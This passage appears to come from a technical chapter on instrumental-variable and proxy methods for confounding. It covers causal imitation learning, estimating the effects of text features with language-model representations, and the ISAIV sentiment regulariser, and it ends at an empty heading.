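Most policies are nonlinear, so both algorithms that Swamy and colleagues propose solve the same equation as Deep IV. They look for a policy g whose error, aₜ − g(sₜ), averages to zero for every value of the previous state.

DoubIL needs a simulator of the craft and imitates twice.

1. It trains a first policy by behavioural cloning. This policy is a biased guide to the pilot's intentions, but it correctly predicts the recorded actions, including the wind's effect on them.
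2. For each recorded state sₜ₋₁, it draws an action from the first policy and uses the simulator to compute the next state. The simulated state contains fresh noise, unrelated to the noise in the recorded action aₜ.
3. It trains a second policy to predict aₜ from the simulated state.

The first two steps replace Deep IV's first network and usually need less data, because an action tends to have fewer dimensions than a state.

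As printed, the algorithm's third step runs an ordinary regression on single simulated states, which has the same flaw as Deep IV's single-draw loss and flattens the policy. In the one-dimensional case, the previous state explains 9/16 of the variance in the current one, so the slope would be −0.28, hardly better than the −0.25 from cloning. In their experiments, however, Swamy and colleagues avoided the flattening by using a loss that averages over several simulated states and takes two independent sets of draws.

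A simulator would not help if the learner tried to reproduce the demonstrated flights in it. The simulator adds no wind, so the pilot's true policy would fly straight there and fail to match the recorded flights, which swerve.

ResiduIL needs no simulator. It is an adversarial method like those in the previous section, in which the policy g trains against a second network h that receives only the previous state. The policy tries to minimise, and h to maximise, the average of

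2(aₜ − g(sₜ)) h(sₜ₋₁) − h(sₜ₋₁)²

Suppose the policy's error averages r at a given value of the previous state. The expression then averages 2rh − h² at that value, which is largest when h = r, where it equals r². So the best h predicts the policy's average error from the previous state, and the policy's loss is the average of r² over previous states.

In the one-dimensional case, the cloned slope of −0.25 leaves an error that averages −0.19 times the previous position. h can detect this pattern, and training adjusts the policy to remove it. A slope of −0.5 leaves no such pattern. The policy and h networks update together, and each step also uses the previous gradient, which helps keep them from cycling without converging.

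### Results on simulated tasks

Swamy and colleagues tested the algorithms on a lunar lander and on two simulated running robots, a cheetah and an ant. The experts were policies trained by reinforcement learning. The researchers added new Gaussian noise to each action, plus the noise from the previous step. The learners received 10 to 50 recorded runs.

On all three tasks, both algorithms came closer than behavioural cloning to the actions the expert intended. On the lander, the advantage was clearest with few recordings. On the cheetah and the ant, they also earned more reward than cloning, and with enough recordings they nearly matched the expert. The noise lasted exactly two steps and was added to the action, as the methods assume, so these results confirm that the methods work when their assumptions hold but don't show whether they would work in real wind.

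Swamy and colleagues also proved that, at any state, the difference between the cloned policy and the instrumental one equals the average confounding noise at that state. Comparing the two policies can therefore show where in the recordings the confounding is strongest, which for the lander was near the centre of the screen. The comparison is reliable only if the instrument is valid.

### When the noise lasts longer than assumed

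Suppose each disturbance affects three actions instead of two, so that uₜ₋₂ also appears in aₜ. The previous state, sₜ₋₁, is now confounded, because uₜ₋₂ also altered the action that led to it. In the one-dimensional case, the true slope is −0.50, and the estimated slopes are as follows.

| Method | Noise lasts two steps | Noise lasts three steps |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | −0.25 | −0.16 |
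| Previous state as instrument | −0.50 | −0.34 |
| State two steps back as instrument | −0.50 | −0.50 |

Zeng, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables*, made the same change in simulated control tasks and found that DoubIL and ResiduIL became much less accurate.

Going further back restores independence but weakens the instrument. With three-step noise, the current position has a correlation of 0.84 with the position one step back, 0.56 with the position two steps back and 0.28 with the position three steps back. Swamy and colleagues proved that the reward the learner loses is at most proportional to κε, where ε is the remaining error in the averaged equation and κ measures how much larger than ε the policy's true error can be. κ grows as the instrument weakens. For a simulated brick sliding on ice, their bound on κ rose into the hundreds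 as they lengthened the noise.

### Confounders that the expert can see

Some hidden factors should influence the learner. If a driver stops at a sign that the car's sensors missed, the sign is a confounder, but the learner should stop too. Swamy suggests giving the model the whole history, so that it can infer the sign from other cars slowing down. A model trained this way by cloning alone often learns to repeat its last action, so a car that begins to turn may keep turning. To prevent this, Swamy lets the model act during training and compares its runs with the expert's.

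Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, handle both kinds of factor from recordings alone. They write

aₜ = f(sₜ, vₜ) + wₜ

where the expert sees v and nobody sees the noise w. In their airline example, v is seasonal demand, which the pricing experts know, and w is the fluctuating operating cost. Fuel cost was the instrument in Deep IV's airline, but here the price is the outcome, so costs that push it up are noise.

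The key assumption behind the DML-IL algorithm is that the noise at one step is independent of the noise k steps earlier, so everything recorded up to step t − k can serve as the instrument. The algorithm first trains a model to generate the missing k steps from that early history. It then trains a policy on the generated histories, which do not contain the noise in the actual recording. The policy's target is the expert's average intended action given the history, because the learner cannot know v exactly.

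Shao and colleagues tested DML-IL on simulated ticket pricing and on three simulated robots that had to run at a changing target speed, which only the expert knew. DML-IL earned more reward than the other methods on all four tasks. ResiduIL removed the noise but could not infer the season or the target speed. In ticket pricing, cloning did little better than acting at random, even with access to the history. DML-IL's advantage shrank as the noise lasted longer. When the noise lasted 20 steps in ticket pricing, its performance was close to ResiduIL's, because a history that ends 20 steps ago contains little information about current demand.

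They also gave DML-IL the wrong k when the true value was 10. Rewards are scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 1 without noise.

| k given to the algorithm | Cheetah | Ticket pricing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (correct) | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| 6 | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

The noise at each step was the average of the last ten random draws, so noise values six steps apart still shared four draws. This overlap did little harm in the cheetah task, but it cut the reward in the ticket-pricing task by over a third. When k is unknown, it is therefore safer to choose a value that is too large, since that only weakens the instrument.

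### Can the data show how long the noise lasts?

Shao and colleagues say that k generally cannot be verified from data, and they leave the choice to people who know the task. Zeng and colleagues propose a test that searches for a valid instrument, working backwards from the previous state. For each candidate, it fits a policy whose error averages zero at every value of the candidate, then checks whether the error's whole distribution, including its spread and shape, is independent of the candidate. The search stops at the first candidate that passes. With enough recordings, the test chose the right state more than 80 percent of the time for every noise distribution they tried, and about 90 percent for the cheetah and the ant.

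Zeng and colleagues prove that the test cannot work if every relation is linear and all the noise is Gaussian. In the one-dimensional case with three-step noise, for example, the method arrives at the wrong slope of −0.34 because that slope makes the error uncorrelated with the previous state. For jointly Gaussian variables, zero correlation means independence, so the invalid instrument passes the test.

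For nonlinear systems, the proof assumes that any wrong policy leaves an error that depends on the candidate, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. The search also accepts a candidate when the test finds no dependence, so it may stop too early if there are few recordings.

Another possible check is to compare the estimates from several past states. With three-step noise the slopes are −0.34, −0.50 and −0.50, and the change after the first shows that the previous state is an invalid instrument. This check can fail if the wind never quite stops. If it loses a tenth of its strength at each step, every past state is confounded, and the slopes from one, two, three and four steps back are −0.07, −0.08, −0.09 and −0.09. These estimates nearly agree, but all of them are far from −0.50. As the instrument moves further back they approach −0.10, a value that depends only on how quickly the wind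 fades, not on the pilot.

If the hidden factor never fades, past states cannot serve as instruments. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (Bo and Ghassami, 2026) uses noisy measurements of the factor instead. Its example is road friction, which an expert driver senses but a learner can only infer from signs such as wheel slip. The method estimates the action the expert would choose most often in a given state, across all levels of friction. The policy is more robust when the sensors change, but it does not adapt to an icy road.

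### What sentences lack

Past states work as instruments because a recording has a time order and an engineer may know from physics how long a gust lasts. A sentence also has an order, but a writer's opinion or choice of topic can affect every word, as well as the label a reader gives the text, so no earlier word is far enough back to be a valid instrument. Confounders in language are also hard to list, so nobody can set a limit on how far their influence extends.

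## Reading a text: when the confounders are other features of the words

Christian Fong and Justin Grimmer showed 1,886 people short Wikipedia biographies of candidates for the US Congress and asked them to rate each candidate from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Each person saw up to four biographies, drawn at random from 1,246. Imai and Nakamura (2026), in *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, use these ratings to ask whether a military background makes people warmer towards a candidate.

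The random draw makes the readers of one biography similar to the readers of another, but the biographies still differ in many ways. One candidate served in the army in 1864, but he also went to Yale, joined the Skull and Bones society and studied law at Harvard. Another, who never served, trained as a printer, studied painting and founded a town in Ohio. If readers prefer the first candidate, the reason may be something other than his army service.

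When the treatment is one feature of a text, the confounders are its other features. They are on the page, but nobody can list them all. For example, if the treatment is military service in a candidate's biography, the confounders include the biography's length, topic and tone, and the schools and towns it mentions, which mean something only to some readers. They also include things the biography implies without stating, such as the candidate's social class. Matching texts doesn't help, because biographies that differ only in military service are very rare. Wibisono and Wang (2026), in *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments*, make the same point about a university's course descriptions, where almost none appears twice, so there is no comparison group for any exact wording.

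An estimate of one feature's effect therefore depends on an approximation of the rest of the language. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2024) shows that any language the approximation misses biases the estimate, as an omitted confounder would in any regression. A richer approximation misses less but causes a different problem.

### Adjusting for too much

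A neural network can turn a text into a long list of numbers, called a representation, which captures far more about the text than a person could write down. An analyst could then compare biographies with similar representations. But the representation also contains the feature under study, so biographies with similar representations will also match on military service, leaving no difference in service whose effect the analyst could estimate.

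Adjustment needs overlap, which means that among texts alike in their other features, some have the feature and some lack it. Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026), in *The Confounder Trap*, worked out how fast overlap disappears. Let e be the probability that a text has the feature, given its representation, and let R be the error rate of the best possible guesser who sees only the representation. The guesser is wrong about a text with probability e or 1 − e, whichever is smaller. Every text with e between α and 1 − α therefore adds at least α to the error, which gives

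share of texts with e between α and 1 − α ≤ R/α

If the guesser is wrong about one text in a hundred, at most 10 percent of texts have a probability between 0.1 and 0.9. The rest have almost no comparable texts on the other side.

Neubrander and colleagues avoid this by masking the words that define the feature before the text reaches the network. If the feature is whether a review is positive or negative, words like "loved" and "hated" are blanked out. The remaining words still show whether the review is about a book or a film, which matters if books and films sell differently. If those words are related to the feature only through the confounders, a representation built from them cannot predict the feature better than the confounders do, so overlap still holds.

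They tested this on simulated documents in which the true effect was 0.5 and a plain comparison of averages overestimated it by 0.110. They used a topic model, which describes each document by its mixture of subjects, in place of the network.

| Adjustment, using weights based on e | Bias | Documents with e outside 0.1 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | 0.090 | 99.98% |
| Defining words deleted | 0.009 | 1.7% |
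| All linear trace of the feature erased | 0.110 | about 0% |

The estimate in the last row is as biased as one with no adjustment. Real confounders predict the feature by definition, so a method that erases everything predictive of the feature erases them too.

A second simulation used about 13,500 sets of real Amazon reviews and replaced the topic model with a language model. For a yes-or-no outcome, masking cut the bias from 0.15 to 0.03 when confounding was weak and from 0.23 to 0.10 when it was strong. The test favored masking because Neubrander and colleagues extracted the simulated confounders from the masked text, so no masked word could be a confounder, whereas some would be in real reviews.

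They also used real consumer complaints, where the true effect is unknown, to ask whether hedged wording changes the chance that a company replies on time. The raw difference was −0.033, and masking reduced it to −0.006, with an interval from −0.035 to 0.023.

Masking a feature requires a list of the words that express it. The list is easy to write for explicit words like "loved" and "hated", but hard when the writer only implies the feature. A reviewer who calls a kettle great for people who enjoy waiting is using a positive word to complain. In a biography, an analyst could mask "army" and "veteran" but miss a sentence about being wounded at Gettysburg, which also suggests military service.

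### Biographies from a language model

Imai and Nakamura use texts produced by a language model because, if the model's internals are open to inspection, they can also obtain the numbers from which it produced each text. They therefore do not need a list of words to hide.

1. For each reader, draw a prompt at random, such as a request for the biography of a politician with some military experience. Have the model write the text with its randomness switched off, so that the internal numbers fully determine the words.
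2. Show the text to the reader and record the rating.
3. Extract the numbers from the model's last layer. With Llama 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, Imai and Nakamura take the 4,096 numbers at the final word-piece of each text.
4. Train a network to compress those numbers into a shorter summary, the deconfounder, from which it predicts the rating. The network has separate outputs for texts with the feature and texts without it.
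5. Estimate the probability that a text has the feature, given its deconfounder. For each text, take the difference between the two predicted ratings, then correct it with the prediction error, weighted by the inverse of that probability.

The random prompts would not be enough. Language models learn which things go together in ordinary writing, so a request for a soldier's biography may also change the home town and schooling it describes, and its tone.

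The fourth step is meant to preserve overlap. Training optimizes the deconfounder only to predict ratings, and the separate outputs already account for the feature, so the summary is under little pressure to retain it. Some earlier methods also train the summary to predict the feature, which pushes it to encode the feature completely. The weights in the fifth step then become very large, since a text with a probability of 0.01 gets a weight of 100.

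Estimating a feature's effect depends on a condition called separability. The feature must not be a function of the confounding features, and changing it must not change them. In Imai and Nakamura's first example, the feature is a male pronoun and the confounder is whether the person is a lawyer or doctor. Separability holds because "He is a doctor" can become "She is a doctor" without changing the profession. In their second example, the feature is the title "Mr." and the confounder is a male pronoun. Separability fails because changing "Mrs. Park loves her children" to "Mr. Park" forces "her" to become "his".

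Military service lies between these cases. An editor can delete a sentence about the army without changing the mention of Yale. But readers may take service as a sign of courage or patriotism, and no edit can remove the mention of service and keep that impression. Such impressions are better counted as part of the effect of service than as confounders, and adjusting for them would remove some of what the researcher wants to measure.

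### How well it works

Imai and Nakamura simulated ratings for 4,000 biographies that Llama 3 wrote. The true effect was between 10 and 20 points. The confounders were the topic and sentiment of the text, which the estimators did not receive. The competing methods build their summaries with BERT, an older language model. The table shows the bias over 200 runs.

| | Weak confounding | Moderate | Strong |
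|---|---|---|---|
| *Separability holds* | | | |
| Raw difference in averages | 3.6 | 8.0 | 86 |
| BERT, predicted ratings only | 1.2 | 3.4 | 112 |
| BERT, with weights | 0.6 | 2.1 | 208 |
| Imai and Nakamura | −0.3 | −1.1 | −15 |
| *Separability probably fails* | | | |
| Raw difference in averages | 2.2 | 4.4 | 44 |
| Imai and Nakamura | 3.2 | 6.7 | 76 |

When separability holds, their method has the least bias of the four in every column, and with weak or moderate confounding its 95 percent intervals contain the truth about 95 percent of the time. Under strong confounding, however, its bias is −15, which is as large as the effect. When separability fails, the method does worse than making no adjustment, and under weak confounding none of its intervals contain the truth. Many of the estimated probabilities are then close to zero, which is a warning sign.

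For the real ratings, Imai and Nakamura had Llama 3 repeat the Wikipedia biographies word for word instead of writing new ones, which yields the model's internal numbers for an existing text. They counted a biography as military if it contained "military", "veteran" or "army", and 362 of the 5,291 ratings were of such biographies.

| Method | Effect of a military background (points out of 100) | 95% interval |
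|---|---|---|
| Imai and Nakamura | 4.9 | 1.9 to 8.6 |
| BERT, predicted ratings only | −4.3 | −4.3 to −4.2 |
| BERT, with weights | 45.7 | 33.7 to 57.7 |

An effect of 46 points is too large to believe, and the BERT-based methods had no overlap, since every estimated probability was below 0.01 or above 0.99. The estimate of 4.9 is believable, though the three keywords are crude. A candidate who served in the navy counts as a civilian unless one of the words appears elsewhere, and one who worked for the Salvation Army counts as a soldier. These errors probably make the estimate too small.

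A better check comes from a later experiment in which Fong and Grimmer built texts about the Hong Kong protests out of randomly chosen passages. Ordinary regression should be nearly right there, because the random choice breaks the link between one passage and the next. For passages about American commitments to Hong Kong, regression gave an effect of 5.2 points in December 2019, Imai and Nakamura's method gave 6.2, and the BERT-based methods gave 26.6 and 24.4. In October 2020 all four estimates were between 1.7 and 2.8. Imai and Nakamura's method therefore stayed close to regression in both periods, but this was an easier test than the biographies because the random choice of passages had already removed most of the confounding.

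### The text as an instrument for what the reader perceives

So far the treatment has been a feature of the text, so everyone who reads the same text gets the same treatment. But one reader notices the name of a regiment and another skims past it. To estimate the effect of believing that a candidate served in the military, a researcher has to ask readers what they believed, and differences between readers can confound the relationship between that belief and their opinion of the candidate. A veteran, for example, is more likely to notice the regiment and may also like soldiers more.

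Imai and Nakamura handle this with an instrument. Let X be 1 if the reader perceives a military background and Y be the rating. The instrument Z is 1 if the text really contains such a background. Write d for the deconfounder, which stands in for the other features of the text. The effect is then a Wald ratio with an adjustment for d in both halves:

β = avg{E[Y | Z=1, d] − E[Y | Z=0, d]} / avg{E[X | Z=1, d] − E[X | Z=0, d]}

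where avg is the average over all texts. The top is the effect of the words on the rating and the bottom is their effect on perception. The ratio describes the compliers, here the readers who perceive a military background if the text has one and not otherwise. To estimate it, the network in the fourth step of the design predicts perception as well as the rating.

Imai and Nakamura prove that the ratio gives this effect under their assumptions, but they have not tried it on data, and the biography experiment did not record what readers perceived. As an invented example, if 65 percent of readers noticed military service when it was there and 5 percent imagined it when it was not, the first stage would be 0.60. Dividing the 4.9-point effect of the words by 0.60 would then give an effect of about 8 points for the perception.

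Pryzant, Card and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties*, studied texts with imperfect labels, such as complaints that a classifier has marked as polite or impolite. Let ε₀ be the share of texts labelled polite that the reader does not find polite, and ε₁ the share labelled impolite that the reader does. They proved that, after adjustment for the rest of the text, constant error rates shrink the estimated effect by a factor of 1 − ε₀ − ε₁. With the invented figures, the factor is 1 − 0.35 − 0.05 = 0.60, the same as the first stage, so dividing by the first stage undoes the shrinkage. Pryzant and colleagues could not do this because they had no record of what readers perceived. They assumed instead that readers perceive what writers intend.

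### Testing the conditions

Relevance is the easy condition to check, because a researcher can ask readers what they noticed and compare the answers for the two kinds of text. Asking before the rating draws attention to the feature, but asking afterwards relies on memory. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), a survey experiment in the United States and Britain, used random assignment as the instrument for the kind of political message people thought they had received. The question came at the end of a long survey, and recognition was lower for messages from humans and for purely informative ones. Forgetting shrinks the recorded first stage, and dividing by a smaller number makes the estimate larger. The researchers instead regard their estimates as conservative, because some people who answered wrongly may only have forgotten.

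The ratio also requires that adding a feature to a text never makes a reader less likely to perceive it. This is plausible for military service but less so for politeness, because a reader may take a plain complaint as polite and a very polite one as sarcastic.

Drawing texts at random makes the instrument independent of the readers' own traits, which confound perception. But military service can be correlated with other words in the text, such as "Yale", so the researcher still needs the deconfounder and separability to handle confounding by those words.

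Exclusion requires that mentioning military service affects the rating only if the reader perceives a military background. Imai and Nakamura concede that this may not be credible, because a feature can influence readers who do not notice it. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013), in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, gave people a report that described crime as either a beast or a virus and asked what should be done about it. When they asked one group which part of the report had influenced them, only 3 percent picked out the metaphor. In two other experiments, 47 percent could recall it. Among 353 people, 54 percent of those who remembered the metaphor chose a policy that matched it, and so did 56 percent of those who had forgotten it.

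If wording works that way, the ratio is badly wrong. Suppose a metaphor shifts everybody's choice by 5 percentage points whether they notice it or not, and 47 percent notice. The ratio then gives an estimated effect of noticing of 5/0.47, or about 11 points, when the true effect is zero.

This evidence is uncertain. With 353 people, the true gap between the two groups could easily be 10 points in either direction, so they may not have reacted equally. *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, a follow-up study, did not reproduce the original effect of the metaphors. *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* later pooled three experiments with 1,123 people and found that readers of the beast version were more likely to favour enforcement. Recall is also a poor measure of perception, as the follow-up study acknowledges, since people can register a word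 as they read and forget it a minute later. Even so, these experiments do not support the claim that words affect readers only through what they can report.

A text can also affect what readers do through their feelings. *Interpreting TSLS Estimators in Information Provision Experiments* (2023) covers studies that give people facts and measure how their beliefs and actions change. Exclusion here means that the facts change actions only through beliefs. An emotional reaction is compatible with exclusion if it only affects what people come to believe, but it violates exclusion if it affects their actions directly. For example, a passage about a wounded soldier might make a reader warm to a candidate.

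A yes-or-no question about perception also misses changes among readers who would answer yes either way. Some readers assume that a candidate who sounds disciplined must have served in the military. If they read a biography with combat medals, their answer is still yes, but their rating goes up. The ratio then wrongly attributes that increase to the readers whose answers changed.

*A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks* (2026) replaces the exclusion condition with the assumption that several check questions are unrelated to one another once attention, treatment and the person's recorded traits are held fixed. Its method allows a treatment to affect people whose attention it did not change, and allows answers to the check questions to be wrong. The new assumption may be easier to believe than exclusion, though one lapse of memory can cause wrong answers to two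 questions in the same survey.

A campaign deciding whether to mention a candidate's army record needs only the effect of the words, which is the numerator of the ratio. The exclusion restriction matters only for dividing that effect by the denominator.

### Two texts about the same hidden factor

Proximal inference is a different way to handle an unobserved confounder. It uses two imperfect measurements of the confounder, called proxies. *Proximal Causal Inference with Text Data* (Chen, Bhattacharya and Keith, 2024) obtains both from written records. In its example, doctors give stroke patients either a drug that dissolves clots or one that thins the blood. The hidden confounder is atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that is missing from the hospital's tables but may be mentioned in its notes. The text here is evidence about the confounder, whereas in the biographies it was the treatment.

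Suppose that the outcome is Y = βX + γU plus noise, and that two proxies are P = U + e and Q = U + e′, with errors e and e′ unrelated to each other and to everything else. Adjusting for P alone fails, because P is a noisy version of U. But the errors in P average zero at any given X and Q, so E[P | X, Q] = E[U | X, Q], and therefore

E[Y | X, Q] = βX + γ E[P | X, Q]

The analyst predicts P from X and Q, then regresses Y on X and the prediction. This is two-stage least squares, with Q as an instrument for the noisy proxy P.

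The errors in the two proxies must be unrelated, so the proxies cannot come from the same note. Chen and colleagues take two kinds of note from before the treatment, such as a nurse's notes and a heart scan report, and ask a language model whether the patient is likely to have the condition. In a simulation with a true effect of 1.3, the estimate was 1.304 with separate texts and 1.430 with a single text. With real hospital notes and simulated treatments and outcomes, they also needed two different language models, perhaps because one model tends to give the same answer whatever the note contains.

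They check the proxies with an odds ratio, which measures how strongly the two answers go together. It should be above 1, because both answers reflect the same condition, and below a limit that the analyst chooses, because a very strong association suggests that the notes share something else. With a limit of 2, two of the combinations they highlight passed, one of them narrowly, with an upper confidence bound of 1.995. Both gave estimates with little bias, while most combinations that failed gave biased ones. For one combination that failed, Chen and colleagues read a sample of the notes and found other hidden confounders. For example, one patient had lung cancer, which affected both notes and was neither the named confounder nor among the recorded ones.

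The analyst has to name the confounder before asking a language model about it, so the method cannot adjust for features of a text that nobody has thought of. It might help when the confounder is a trait of the reader. For example, if a reader's politics confounds what they perceive in a biography, two of their earlier posts could supply the two proxies.

### Steering a model's writing

Another approach is to produce texts that differ in little except the feature. Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, do this by altering a language model's internal activity. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks this activity into thousands of components, many with a recognisable meaning such as insults or Marxism. At each step of the writing, they add a multiple of one component's direction to the activity, without changing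 the prompt.

Steering also changes features other than its target. In one example, a resident tells a city council that it should ban leaf blowers, and the model replies as a council member. Without steering, the reply thanks the resident and supports the ban. With mild steering towards insults, the reply is still polite but argues against the ban. With strong steering, it sneers at the resident. A reader who dislikes a steered reply may therefore be reacting to its position on the ban rather than to any insult.

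Feldman and colleagues therefore adjust for a representation of each text, but have the same overlap problem, because the representation predicts the steered feature almost perfectly. They remove the part of each number in the representation that the feature predicts and adjust for the rest. In simulations with a true effect of 5, this had much less bias than adjusting for the full representation.

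The masking study gives a reason for doubt, since erasing every linear trace of the feature brought back the unadjusted estimate, and the same should happen here. In a linear regression, when the controls are uncorrelated with the treatment, its coefficient equals the raw difference between the groups. If insulting replies also oppose the ban more often, the subtraction removes that difference from the controls and leaves it in the estimate. The simulations could hardly reveal this, because Feldman and colleagues computed the simulated outcomes from the representation after the subtraction. Their proof allows for the problem by bounding the bias by how much the other features still differ between the groups, but nobody can measure that difference directly.

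The researcher sets the steering strength, so it could serve as an instrument for how insulting a reply seems, but the exclusion restriction would probably fail. In the leaf-blower replies, the strength also changes which side the reply takes, and readers can react to that without perceiving any insult.

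## Random edits to sentences as an instrument for sentiment classifiers

Researchers have also trained classifiers on randomly changed examples, using the random changes as the instrument. *Adversarial Visual Robustness by Causal Intervention* (Tang, Tao and Zhang, 2021) does this for images with a method called CiiV. Attackers can fool an image classifier with changes too faint for people to see. Tang and colleagues attribute this to hidden confounders such as small textures, which accompany certain labels in the training data without defining them. Their instrument is a random mask that keeps more pixels near one point than further away. They assume that a mask shrinks the real object's contribution to the classifier's output in proportion to α, the share of pixels it keeps, and leaves the contribution of the misleading patterns unchanged. A regulariser penalises outputs that do not shrink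 in this proportion.

*Causal Intervention Improves Implicit Sentiment Analysis* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) presents ISAIV, a method that applies the same regulariser to sentences, using random edits to the words instead of masks.

### Opinions without opinion words

"The waiter poured water on my hand and walked away" is a complaint that contains no negative word. To classify such sentences, a model has to infer the feeling from the facts, a task called implicit sentiment analysis. The example comes from *Learning Implicit Sentiment in Aspect-based Sentiment Analysis with Supervised Contrastive Pre-Training* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2021), which used a standard collection of restaurant and laptop reviews. Each label in the collection describes the opinion of one aspect, such as the price or the battery. Li and colleagues found no opinion word about the aspect in 27 percent of the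 restaurant cases and 30 percent of the laptop cases.

Wang and colleagues argue that classifiers do badly on these cases because they learn to look for opinion words anywhere in the sentence. They list four kinds of word that can mislead a classifier and give an example of each, a review that ISAIV got right and plain BERT, trained on the same data, got wrong.

| Misleading words | Review | Plain BERT's wrong answer |
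|---|---|---|
| Praise or blame for another aspect | The food was "definitely good" but did not justify the price | Positive about the price |
| Words in a clause that the next one contradicts | The writer was "a little concerned" about a touch pad but found it fine | Negative about the touch pad |
| Words in a rhetorical question or sarcasm | How can the owners "hope to stay in business with service like this?" | Positive about the service |
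| Neutral words that mostly appeared with one label | "The steak melted in my mouth" | Negative about the steak |

In the last case, 83.33 percent of the aspects that appeared alongside "melted" had a negative label. That is five in six, so the percentage may come from very few reviews.

In their causal diagram, the sentence is the treatment, its sentiment is the outcome, and the misleading words are the confounder. They regard a randomised trial as impractical for natural language, and they reject back-door and front-door adjustment because both need more observed variables. They argue that sarcasm and rhetorical questions take too many forms for anyone to record them all.

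### From random edits to a penalty

The instrument is a random edit, and each edit produces a new copy of the sentence. Wang and colleagues use four kinds:

- swapping words;
- deleting words;
- inserting related words;
- replacing words with synonyms.

These edits are a common form of data augmentation, and Wang and colleagues generated some of their copies with the published code for *EDA* (Wei and Zou, 2019). In Wei and Zou's example, a film review begins "A sad, superior human comedy". Their synonym edit changed "sad" to "lamentable", and their deletion edit removed "comedy".

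The first stage measures how much each edit changes the sentence. BERT turns the original sentence x and the edited copy xᵢ into lists of numbers, M(x) and M(xᵢ). Training then looks for the single multiplier αᵢ that brings the two lists closest together, by minimising

‖M(xᵢ) − αᵢM(x)‖

Wang and colleagues conclude that an edited sentence is approximately a scaled-down version of the original, xᵢ ≈ αᵢx. In CiiV, by contrast, α does not have to be fitted, because the share of pixels a mask keeps is known.

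For the second stage, write s for the contribution of the sentence's real meaning to the classifier's output, and u for the contribution of the misleading words and all other errors. Wang and colleagues assume that an edit scales s and leaves u alone, so the output for copy i is

yᵢ = αᵢs + u

The regulariser takes every pair of copies and adds up

‖αⱼyᵢ − αᵢyⱼ‖

Substituting the expression for each output gives

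αⱼyᵢ − αᵢyⱼ = αⱼαᵢs + αⱼu − αᵢαⱼs − αᵢu = (αⱼ − αᵢ)u

The real-meaning term s cancels, so the penalty for the pair equals |αᵢ − αⱼ| times the size of u. For example, if s = 2, u = 1, and two copies have α values of 0.9 and 0.8, the outputs are 2.8 and 2.6, and the penalty is |0.8 × 2.8 − 0.9 × 2.6| = 0.1. If the classifier gave the misleading words no weight, the outputs would be 1.8 and 1.6 and the penalty would be zero. Training minimises the usual classification loss plus β times this penalty, where the researchers choose the weight β.

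The Wald ratio instead recovers s. Subtracting one output from the other cancels u and leaves (αᵢ − αⱼ)s, which is then divided by αᵢ − αⱼ. In the example, this gives (2.8 − 2.6)/(0.9 − 0.8) = 2. Tang and colleagues derived this ratio for images but did not train with it, because they expected the subtraction to produce conflicting gradients. ISAIV and CiiV therefore never compute an instrumental estimate. They isolate the part that an instrument normally removes and train the classifier to make it small.

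If two copies have the same α, the penalty on u is zero however much the classifier relies on misleading words. The relevance condition here is therefore that the α values differ. Two edits can change a sentence in different ways and still have equal α values. Wang and colleagues argue that the instrument is relevant because an edit always changes the sentence, which is therefore not enough. If four edits each alter about a tenth of the words, their α values could easily be within 0.01 of each other, and the penalty would then be a hundredth of u. The published results omit the fitted α values, so readers cannot tell how strong the instrument was.

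### How much ISAIV improved on BERT

Wang and colleagues tested ISAIV on the restaurant and laptop reviews and on CLIPEval, a set of sentences from psychological research that express sentiment only implicitly. As a control, they trained BERT with the edited copies as additional examples but without the penalty. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| | Plain BERT | BERT with 4 edited copies | With 8 | With 16 | ISAIV |
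|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPEval | 87.06 | 85.71 | 86.52 | 85.44 | 88.95 |
| Restaurants, all cases | 85.09 | 84.20 | 80.98 | 77.59 | 87.05 |
| Restaurants, implicit cases | 64.04 | 64.04 | 50.94 | 52.81 | 69.66 |
| Laptops, all cases | 77.90 | 76.65 | 75.71 | 74.61 | 80.41 |
| Laptops, implicit cases | 69.71 | 63.43 | 69.71 | 65.71 | 78.29 |

The scores on implicit cases that Wang and colleagues label as F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, are almost certainly accuracies. Each one corresponds to a whole number of correct answers, and Li and colleagues, who supplied most of the comparison scores, call them accuracies.

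ISAIV got 186 of the 267 implicit restaurant cases right, and plain BERT got 171. On the 175 implicit laptop cases, ISAIV got 137 right and BERT got 122. The gains were concentrated in the implicit cases, as Wang and colleagues predicted. On explicit cases, ISAIV got only seven more right than BERT out of 853 for restaurants and one more out of 463 for laptops.

The CLIPEval gain is seven sentences out of 371, which could easily be chance. The tables also don't show the spread across repeated training runs, and plain BERT's score varies between runs. On the restaurant reviews, it got 936 of 1,120 right in Li and colleagues' run and 953 in Wang and colleagues' run. That difference of 17 is not much smaller than ISAIV's overall gain of 22.

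The control shows that the extra sentences alone did not produce the improvement. Edited copies mostly made BERT worse, which Wang and colleagues attribute to noise. Wei and Zou had already expected their edits to add little to a pre-trained model like BERT. Karimi, Rossi and Prati (2021), in *AEDA*, argue that random deletion discards information and so misleads the network.

The control does not show that the instrumental reasoning is correct, because ISAIV adds both a comparison between the outputs for different copies and a weighting of those outputs by α. Setting every α to 1 would separate the two, since the penalty would then only push the model to give the same output for every copy. The published tables do not include this test.

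The closest evidence comes from CiiV, which Tang and colleagues tested on small photographs in 100 classes. They averaged accuracy over unaltered images and four kinds of attack. A plain classifier scored 15.75 percent, one trained on masked copies without the penalty scored 37.07, and the full method scored 38.69. The masked copies therefore produced 21 of the 23 points of improvement, and the penalty with its α weights added less than two.

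### The number of edits and the weight of the penalty

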